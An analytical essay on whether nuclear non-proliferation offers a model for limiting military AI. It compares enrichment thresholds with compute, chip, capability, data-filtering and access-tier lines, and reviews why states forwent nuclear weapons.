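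Smith gives a better answer by comparing cars with tanks. People can kill with cars, but governments let the public drive because restricting cars as tightly as guns would wreck the economy. Banning private tanks does little economic harm because tanks have almost no civilian use. AI agents are closer to cars, which suggests licences for some users, safety standards and liability for harm, with much stricter rules for the few capabilities that could cause mass deaths. These measures would be a reasonable response to the teenager in Smith's example, but they would not settle the Pentagon dispute, in which the user was the state and the supplier wanted the restrictions.

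### What a line drawn by use depends on

Anthropic's exclusions lasted about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its product. So a supplier and a military can agree by contract to permit some uses of a model and exclude others. It is unknown whether the military kept to the agreement, because Anthropic had no way to check.

The exclusions also depended on the customer having no other supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets common conditions so that a buyer cannot turn to a less demanding seller, but AI companies have no such agreement. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel a company to supply it or make do with models whose weights are public.

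A company could try to make its limits firmer by training the model to refuse the excluded uses, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, such training can itself make the company a supply-chain risk. Canada could cut off India's nuclear supplies without worrying about Indian law, but Anthropic was trying to restrain the government that regulates it.

One case cannot show that such limits always fail. This administration was unusually hostile to Anthropic, and another might have ended the contract and left the rest of the company's business alone. The case also provides little evidence about whether anyone can distinguish the two excluded uses from permitted ones, because the parties fought over who could set the limits, not over an alleged breach. The Pentagon did promise to keep its use of AI within the law, so if Congress banned lethal autonomous weapons, a contract for "all lawful uses" would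 exclude them whichever company supplied the model.

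## Does AI have an equivalent of the line between reactor fuel and weapons material?

The 20% enrichment line for uranium is a convention, but four things make it useful. Inspectors can measure enrichment with an instrument. Almost all nuclear electricity comes from uranium well below the line, so a country loses little by staying below it. Crossing the line takes an enrichment plant and some time, although a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work needed to cross it. Finally, an inspector who measures a cylinder of uranium learns very little about the country's other industries or its army.

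The line between reactor fuel and weapons material marks a property that a bomb needs but most civilian users don't. Governments and AI companies have drawn five kinds of line that might mark a similar property in AI, though mostly for other reasons.

| Line | Can outsiders measure it? | Does most civilian value lie below it? | Does crossing it take time and equipment? | Can inspectors check it without learning other secrets? |
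| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium at 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less for a state with an enrichment plant | Mostly |
| Training compute | Roughly | No, the best commercial models are above it | Yes, but less each year | Partly |
| Chip performance | Yes | Only for phones and most home computers | Yes, unless a buyer can rent or smuggle chips | Yes, if they only count chips |
| Dangerous capability | Only with access to the model | In biology, mostly; in hacking, no | Not much, once a strong model exists | Partly |
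| Removal of hazardous data | Only indirectly, by testing the model | In biology, mostly; in hacking, no | In biology, sometimes | No, if they have to see the data |
| Access tiers | No, only the company sees who uses what | Yes | A few months, until open models catch up | No |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model that uses 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

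The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds lapsed when President Trump revoked the order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also use 10²⁶.

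None of these laws is meant to separate civilian from military AI. The European act mentions military use only to exempt systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, however much compute went into them.

Compute is fairly easy to estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might run at 40% of that rate during training. Ten thousand of them would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. An inspector who knew how many chips a data centre had, and how long they had been running, could work out the largest model anyone could have trained there. This is partly why Hickey considers compute the most promising of a model's three inputs for telling civilian from military use, although an inspector could not tell from the total what the computing was for.

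The bigger problem is that the line doesn't separate civilian from military uses. By June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, including the ones that people use to write code and summarise documents. A country that stayed below the line would give up the best civilian models but could still train software to recognise tanks, which needs far less compute. By contrast, uranium enriched below the line for weapons material can fuel power stations but isn't suitable for bombs.

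A line drawn at a fixed amount of training compute also loses its meaning over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to keep up, but it then covers more and more ordinary software. The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb has also fallen as designs have improved, but much more slowly.

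### Chips and export rules

American export rules score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more and also had fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections for China. A year later the United States dropped the connection test, and the revised limits covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that scores about 5,300. In January 2026 the United States began considering sales to China case by case for chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times the original limit.

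Chip limits meet most of the criteria well. Only a few companies can make the best chips, anyone can look up the specifications, and an inspector can count chips without seeing what they compute. The limits again do poorly on civilian value, because civilians need the same chips. Consumer chips such as the one in the gaming card create another difficulty. Baker notes that rules on large training runs would work only if people could not use ordinary consumer chips to get round them, so the limit must either be low enough to affect consumers or leave a gap.

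The American government has tried to deal with this by setting limits based on the buyer's country. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, eighteen close partners could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy hardly any. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly the equivalent of 50,000 H100s each through 2027. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, the rule also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The Trump administration began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect.

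A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the rule that closed this gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, an arms-embargoed country or Macau. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will be diverted.

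The American rule depends on where the customer's parent company has its headquarters. A Chinese hospital group and a Chinese missile designer face the same restriction, which makes the rule easier to enforce but means it doesn't separate civilian from military uses.

China has proposed its own controls. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export catalogue. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The catalogue bans companies from exporting "prohibited" technologies and requires a review for "restricted" ones, according to a translation of the previous version, MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

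The draft is full of numbers. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis in a Chinese magazine, the restricted list would include:

- the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights) or ranks among the world's ten most capable
- agents that can, among other things, break a job into at least 20 steps, work in groups of at least 60, or choose correctly among at least 200 software tools 90% of the time
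- designs for various chips made with 14-nanometre or finer processes
- technology for computing clusters with 10,000 or more AI chips

The parameter limit and the compute limit measure different things. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. If a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That model would be at the parameter limit but at less than a tenth of the compute limit.

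More importantly, the draft exempts technology that is already public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong expects their open versions to escape the controls. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is also above the limit, would not, because Baidu has kept it closed. This exemption makes more sense if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from selling or moving valuable technology abroad than if it is to keep Chinese AI out of foreign weapons, because a foreign army can use a model most easily when it can download the weights. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang [谢 and 黄], 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson also said that selling access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting it.

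A few entries do concern military use. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of agents designed for highly sensitive settings such as national defence. This restriction depends on purpose, so it works only if the developer built the agent for such a setting. Another entry comes closer to a measurement and would restrict an agent that meets all three of these conditions: it plans at least 20 steps ahead or coordinates at least ten agents, it controls at least ten units in changing conditions with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and it beats 90% of people at standard strategy games.

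This is the most interesting threshold in either country's rules because it describes something that a drone swarm needs and an office assistant does not. But Rong points out that it could also cover the technology behind video games. Programs from Tencent and NetEase already beat 99% of the best human players at games such as *StarCraft II* and *Honor of Kings*. Companies could still export the games, but they might need a licence for the decision-making engines. Warehouse robots could raise the same problem.

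CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) reports that the ministry has promised to remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. It will probably have to do so often.

### Dangerous capabilities

AI companies have mostly stopped relying on compute to measure a model's danger and instead test what the model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit serious flaws by itself. A model rated "High" needs additional safeguards before release. OpenAI applied the biology rating to its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and the cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

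A threshold for AI capability can be harder to measure than uranium enrichment, where an inspector can tell 19% from 21% with little dispute. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, and released it under stricter protections.

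Capability tests measure something closer to the actual danger. An outsider can run many of them through ordinary access to a model, without seeing its weights or training data. But a military model's score is itself a secret, because a defence ministry that disclosed it would be telling rivals how well its systems could attack their networks.

The thresholds are also poorly suited to separating civilian from military use, because they measure how much a model helps a novice or a small group, whereas a state's weapons laboratory already employs experts. The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had in 2025 cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and Google's also covers manipulation. None sets a threshold for planning a military campaign or choosing targets, so a model could do both very well without crossing any threshold.

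### Finding flaws, fixing them and exploiting them

The line is hardest to draw in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes of memory for a user's name but never checks the name's length. To confirm the flaw, an engineer enters a 200-character name and watches the program overwrite the adjacent memory. The engineer then adds a length check and enters the same name again to test the fix. An attacker has to find the same flaw and enter the same kind of name, but puts instructions in the second hundred characters instead of filler.

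Modern computers have protections that make this last step difficult, so an attacker has to do some work that an engineer can often skip. China's draft tries to draw its line at this step by prohibiting exports of AI technology for generating malicious code but only restricting exports of AI technology for finding vulnerabilities. The distinction is reasonable, but defenders also write working attacks, for example to show a reluctant manager that a flaw is serious. And once a company publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

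Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, tested how much hacking skill a developer can remove. Its engineers noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training, although they had not set out to teach it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that they traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. They removed both from the training of the version they planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding work.

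They then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each version received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
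| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts made the model fail twice as often, but they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The rest of the improvement seems to have come with better programming skill. These are Moonshot's figures on its own test. Maier describes cuts only in the later stages of training, so filtering the data from the beginning might do more, but that filtering would still have to preserve the programming skill that customers pay for. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to restore the missing material through fine-tuning.

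Moonshot aimed only to avoid pushing open models beyond what closed ones could already do. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

K3.1 Pro also poses a problem for compute thresholds. Kimi's launch post describes it as K3 with much more post-training, so its hacking score rose from 33% to 81% without a new base model. A law that counted only the compute used in the initial training run would have missed this increase.

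### Where filtering works better

Removing hazardous data seems to work better in biology than in software. Doctors and crop scientists can be excellent at their jobs without knowing how to make a virus more transmissible, and the relevant details appear in a fairly small part of the scientific literature. Programmers, however, are worse at their jobs if they don't understand software flaws.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner. Restoring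 the filtered knowledge therefore takes some time and data, but nothing comparable to an enrichment plant.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a larger model might work out missing facts from what it learned elsewhere. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a weaker effect from filtering, which lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over guessing.

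Models trained on DNA are a harder case. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a model that reads and writes genetic sequences. In *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people and recovered some of the missing ability. The model could identify mutations that help the coronavirus escape immunity only slightly better than chance, but the sequences it needed were in public databases. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments restrict access to a small share of new biological data, such as experiments that link changes in a virus to how easily it spreads, and leave the rest open. Producing such data takes laboratories and money, so restricting access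 to it is probably the closest equivalent in AI to controlling nuclear material.

However, nearly every state has already renounced biological weapons under the 1972 convention. An army loses no lawful weapon when a developer removes this material, and its doctors can still use the model. Filtering therefore separates permitted biology from prohibited biology. That is valuable, but we can learn little from it about lawful military uses that armed forces want to keep, such as cyber operations.

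### Deciding who gets access

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous skill from a model can still limit who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. An Epoch AI review that June found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

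On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, and in November it announced version 5.2 of both models. Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model. A customer who asks for a payroll system gets the full model, while one who asks for a working attack may get an answer from the weaker one. OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, places fewer restrictions on verified security professionals.

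Access tiers preserve civilian value well, because most people never ask for anything that triggers the safeguards. They are weaker as a barrier, because the company decides who is trustworthy and which requests are dangerous, and outsiders can't see the customer list or the requests. A thief who copied the weights would also bypass the tiers completely.

Competitors can also learn from the public tier. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs, a technique called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Whatever causes that gap, an access tier can keep a capability from people willing to wait for an open model for about that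 long. Some open developers also delay releases themselves. Z.ai, another Chinese company, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A few months is useful only if defenders fix flaws in that time. In November 2026 *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Because an attacker needs only one of those, defenders have to write, test and install a fix for each.

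Access tiers also tend to admit armed forces, which nuclear rules would exclude. A state without nuclear weapons promises to keep the dangerous material away from its military, but an AI company choosing trustworthy users for its most capable model is likely to include its own government. Before Mythos existed, Anthropic's models for national security customers already refused less than its public ones.

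## Why did so many states forgo nuclear weapons?

Nuclear rules keep weapons material away from most of the world's armed forces, and most governments have accepted this, which few people expected. In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more states might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts the forecast in Asterisk. Only China and Israel had built a bomb by 1973. India and South Africa built one later, and the other four never did, though they had the scientists, industry and money.

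### How many states tried

The number of states that tried to build nuclear weapons depends on what counts as trying. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) uses a dataset that separates the stages. A state "explored" the bomb if it seriously considered building one, even if it never took major steps. It "pursued" the bomb if it went further, for example by making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology that had no other use. Miller's count of 17 countries that pursued the bomb from 1954 onwards comes from Way's updated version of the dataset. Adding the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which already had the bomb by then, brings the total to 20.

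| What happened | States |
| --- | --- |
| Built the bomb and still have it | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Built it and dismantled it | South Africa |
| Stopped before building it | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Lost the programme mainly to war or air strikes | Iraq, Syria |
| Unresolved | Iran |

Other researchers count differently. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) finds that 31 states at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 launched programmes and ten acquired weapons, although another publisher's summary of the paper gives 16 programmes. Jo and Gartzke leave out Australia and Egypt because they treat Australia's work as part of a British project and say that Egypt's ambitions never became an actual programme. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are a separate group because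 they inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them up in return for economic help and security assurances.

About a third of the states that considered building nuclear weapons got them, as did about half of those that made a serious attempt. Most other states never tried. Many of them could not have built a bomb, so their cases provide little evidence about restraint. The states that could have built one but didn't provide better evidence.

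### Enemies and allies

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sorts the explanations into three models, based on security, domestic politics and norms. In the security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in another way. Each new bomb threatens another state, so the American bomb led to the Soviet one, and later China's led to India's and India's to Pakistan's. But threatened states often did not build a bomb. Japan and South Korea did not follow North Korea, and West Germany went without one despite being on the front line of the Cold War.

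Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, explain these exceptions by looking at enemies and allies together. In their theory, a state acquires the bomb only if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs, and if its enemies would lose more by attacking the programme than by living with the result. A country with strong conventional forces can inflict heavy losses on an attacker but has less need of a bomb, while a weak country that badly needs one is easier to attack. An ally makes the bomb less necessary, but also increases the losses an attacker would face.

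A threatened state can therefore get nuclear weapons if it is strong enough to deter an attack, or if it is protected by an ally it doesn't fully trust. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a weak state getting the bomb without a nuclear-armed protector. Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed in 2025 and again in 2026, fits the pattern so far.

A state that wants to stop an ally's nuclear programme can promise more protection or threaten to withdraw the protection it already gives. Debs and Monteiro expect threats to work only on weak allies, since a strong one could finish the bomb alone. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's history between 1954 and 1969 that the protecting state may need to threaten to leave as well as make promises.

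The security model is harder to test than it looks. Sagan complained that scholars too often start with a government's decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. They could also infer an ally's reliability from the decision. France in the 1950s and South Korea in the 1970s both had reason to doubt American protection, but only France built the bomb. One difference is that the United States threatened South Korea with sanctions, but not France.

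### Coalitions, leaders and norms

Sagan's domestic politics model starts with people inside the state who gain from a bomb, such as nuclear scientists, military officers and politicians who need votes. India is his main example. If China's 1964 test had made a bomb necessary for India, it could probably have built one by the late 1960s, but its leaders argued for years. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought a bomb too expensive. One head of the atomic energy commission lobbied for it, but his successor ordered the work to stop. When Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test, she did not ask the armed forces how they would use the weapon. Her government was very unpopular, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that this does not prove she acted for domestic reasons, but the security model does not easily explain the ten-year delay after China's test.

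Domestic politics can also end a programme. Argentina and Brazil wound down their nuclear rivalry during the 1980s and jointly renounced the bomb in 1990, even though Argentina's loss to a nuclear power in the 1982 Falklands War should have made a bomb more attractive. Sagan attributes the two countries' change of course to new civilian governments, whose supporters among banks and exporters wanted access to world markets and had no use for costly nuclear projects.

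The political scientist Etel Solingen made this into a general theory. Governments that depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it brings isolation, while inward-looking governments are more likely to want it. Solingen allows an exception for trade-dependent governments with an inward-looking neighbour that is seeking the bomb. Debs and Monteiro object that South Korea, which had such a neighbour, did not restart its own programme when North Korea built the bomb in the 2000s. This weakens the exception more than the main theory. They also note that Egypt, Iraq and Libya were inward-looking and never got the bomb, though Iraq, at least, tried to.

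In a 2006 book, Jacques Hymans argued that very few leaders really want the bomb, and that those who do are "oppositional nationalists", who both fear a particular enemy and feel sure that their nation is its equal or better. In Australia, one of his cases, Prime Minister John Gorton wanted to keep the option of a bomb in the late 1960s, but his successors dropped it, although the region had hardly changed. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) found that leaders who had once taken part in a rebellion were more likely to pursue the bomb. Theories about individual leaders help explain why policy changes when a new leader takes office, but they are less useful for explaining restraint that lasts through a dozen governments.

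In the norms model, governments copy what they think a respectable modern state does. Sagan compares nuclear weapons to national airlines, which some poor countries run at a loss because modern states are supposed to have them. In the 1950s a bomb could bring a state prestige, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped make acquiring one seem like bad behaviour. Robichaud thinks this norm may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure.

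The norm's effect is hard to measure. Six of today's nine nuclear states had the bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970. India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea held its first test after announcing its withdrawal. Members have a far better record of forgoing the bomb than non-members, but the states that most wanted one had good reason to stay out. Debs and Monteiro add that much of what looks like persuasion was pressure from the great powers. Sagan partly agrees, because he doubts that the norm could have spread without those powers.

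Sagan concluded that each model explains some cases well and others badly. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* defends the security model by arguing that security concerns also shape domestic politics and norms. That is probably true, but it makes the model very hard to disprove.

### Four states

In the late 1940s, Swedish officials planned to obtain plutonium for a bomb as a by-product of generating electricity. But the heavy water for the reactors came from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. A reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium would not have made commercial sense until about 1975. By 1963, Sweden's nuclear officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States also supplied the fuel for these reactors, subject to inspections,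 and kept the price low to encourage countries to choose them.

Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and then built twelve large power reactors. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the country had become a leader of the disarmament movement by the 1960s. The norm against nuclear weapons may have made giving up the bomb easier to defend, but the decision also suited the power industry.

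**South Korea** began its weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to reduce its military support and cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada said it would not sell South Korea power reactors unless it gave up the plant. South Korea badly needed those reactors after the 1973 oil crisis. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in 1976. The weapons programme ended later in the decade, and South Korea now exports reactors. Miller considers the threat to military support central but the threat to nuclear trade important too.

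**South Africa** is the only state to have built its own bombs and then destroyed them. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion, especially after Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, and that the danger had passed by 1989. South Africa apparently planned to reveal or test a bomb if Soviet-backed forces attacked, hoping to shock the United States into helping.

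Sagan doubts this account. South African scientists started research in 1971, with the approval of the minister of mines, and tested a model of the device in May 1974, well before the Cubans came. The first device was too big for an aircraft to carry, which suggests that nobody had consulted the air force. In September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, de Klerk requested a report on dismantling the six weapons. His government later burned the programme's records, probably because it feared what white extremists or a government led by the African National Congress might do with them.

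The evidence about the origins of South Africa's weapons programme is stronger than the evidence about its end. South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement in 1988 on Namibian independence and the withdrawal of Cuban troops, so the threat was shrinking before de Klerk took office. Both explanations of the dismantling may be right. After dismantling its weapons, South Africa kept its Koeberg nuclear power station and a research reactor that became one of the world's main sources of medical isotopes.

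**Japan** has studied whether to build nuclear weapons but, in Way's data, never pursued them. American protection, public opinion and the treaty all discouraged it, and Miller says their effects are difficult to separate. He also cites the nuclear industry, which imports its uranium and would probably lose its supply if Japan started a weapons programme. When North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb, because doing so might endanger their plans for reprocessing.

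### What a state kept when it gave up the bomb

None of these countries had to give up an important part of its civilian economy. They kept their reactors, hospitals, factories and conventional armed forces, and they saved the cost of the weapons. Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said in 1974 that if his country had enough conventional arms it would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. The programme had begun two years earlier, so he was probably bargaining for arms, but he evidently expected people to believe that the bomb was the expensive choice.

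The low economic cost of forgoing nuclear weapons cannot explain which states stopped, because it was low for both South Korea, which stopped, and Pakistan, which built the bomb. Threats, alliances and pressure explain much more of the difference between the two countries.

However, the pressure worked partly because countries could give up the bomb without giving up nuclear power. This let the United States tell South Korea and Taiwan to choose between a bomb and a supply of reactor fuel. If power reactors had needed a weapons programme to run, the threat to cut off fuel would have been much weaker, because a country that gave up the bomb would have lost its nuclear electricity anyway.

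Disputes over enrichment and reprocessing plants provide a rough test of this argument, because the plants have civilian value. If losing civilian benefits matters to governments, they should resist giving up these plants more than they resist giving up the bomb, and many have. Japan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1976. The next year President Carter tried to stop it from opening its first reprocessing plant, but Japan fought the decision and won permission to run the plant. Brazil and Iran have also defended their enrichment plants as part of their right to nuclear power. The test is imperfect, since a government may want such a plant partly because it could make bomb material.

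Giving up nuclear weapons could harm a state's security much more than its economy. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads in 1994, but it invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons and might not have been able to keep them, but many Ukrainians now regret the decision. The low economic cost is therefore best seen as something that made widespread renunciation possible. A state still needed some other way to feel safe, or an outside power strong enough to insist that it forgo the weapons.

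### Latency as a hedge

States can also make renunciation less risky by keeping the ability to build a bomb quickly, which is known as latency. Researchers usually measure latency by whether a country has had enrichment or reprocessing facilities. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries developed such facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear power programmes. A latent state can reassure its neighbours that it has no bomb while reminding them that it could build one. The treaty allows for this, since a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

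Japan is the usual example. In recent years it has owned about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The roughly 9 tonnes in Japan would be enough for more than 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan says the plutonium is for reactor fuel, and inspectors monitor it. The stock grew largely because Japan's plans for using the fuel fell behind, so its size is poor evidence of a secret plan. But having the plutonium would let Japan skip what is usually the hardest step in making a bomb.

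Scholars disagree about whether latency makes the world safer. Miller points out that a state without a bomb cannot start a nuclear war, and thinks that several latent states would have moved closer to a bomb if the United States had not watched and threatened them. Mattiacci and Jones find that latency makes a state more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb. Both could be right, since latency may keep a nervous government from building a bomb today and make one easier to build later.

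South Korea shows that a state can reconsider its decision to forgo nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat grew. Polls around that time found that about 70% of South Koreans favoured a South Korean bomb. In April the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Debs and Monteiro would predict roughly this outcome for an ally that had become much stronger since the 1970s, when Washington relied mainly on threats.

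Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has rejected a South Korean bomb but wants more control over the country's nuclear fuel. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. If that happens, South Korea will have the kind of plant that the United States made it cancel in 1976, while still counting as a state that has renounced the bomb.

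## Can a state renounce military AI and keep civilian AI?

A state that renounces nuclear weapons gives up one kind of device, and governments broadly agree on what it is. They don't agree on what counts as military AI, which could include a drone that picks its own targets, a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports or the payroll software at a naval base. A state could give up the drone and keep its civilian AI at almost no economic cost. Giving up all three would greatly weaken its armed forces, and it would struggle to prove to a rival that it had done so.

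### Three possible promises

From narrowest to broadest, a state could promise to give up a class of weapon or a particular use of AI, to keep AI out of its armed forces, or to forgo frontier AI in the whole country. The entries below are rough judgements based on the cases in earlier sections.

| What the state gives up | Military cost | Economic cost | Could others check? | Time to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
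| A class of weapon or use | Small for nuclear launch decisions, large for drones that face jamming | Almost none | Poorly, if only the software differs | Days or weeks if the hardware exists, otherwise months or years |
| All AI in the armed forces | Large | Small | Hardly, without searching military networks | Months for office and planning tools, years for a system like Maven |
| Frontier AI altogether | Large | Very large | Fairly well for training models, poorly for using them | Years to build data centres, days to download a model |

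Giving up some kinds of weapon weakens a military more than giving up others. Leaders lose little by promising that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, since few want to hand that decision to a machine. An army fighting with drones would lose much more by giving up autonomy, because an autonomous drone can finish an attack after the enemy jams its radio link.

That promise would also be hard to check. A software setting might determine whether a drone waits for an operator to approve each target or attacks without asking. Cyber weapons would be even harder to check. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) points out that inspectors can count stored explosives without reducing their number, whereas a digital arsenal loses its value once a rival has a list of its contents.

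A promise to keep AI out of the armed forces altogether would cost AI companies very little revenue, but the armed forces would lose much more, including the labour that the US military's Maven system saves in targeting. It is also unclear what the promise would cover. Armed forces have automated their work since the Second World War, and *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) notes that no international agreement has ever restricted automation. Inspectors would have to decide whether route-planning software counts as AI, and any officer could break the promise by using an AI app on a phone.

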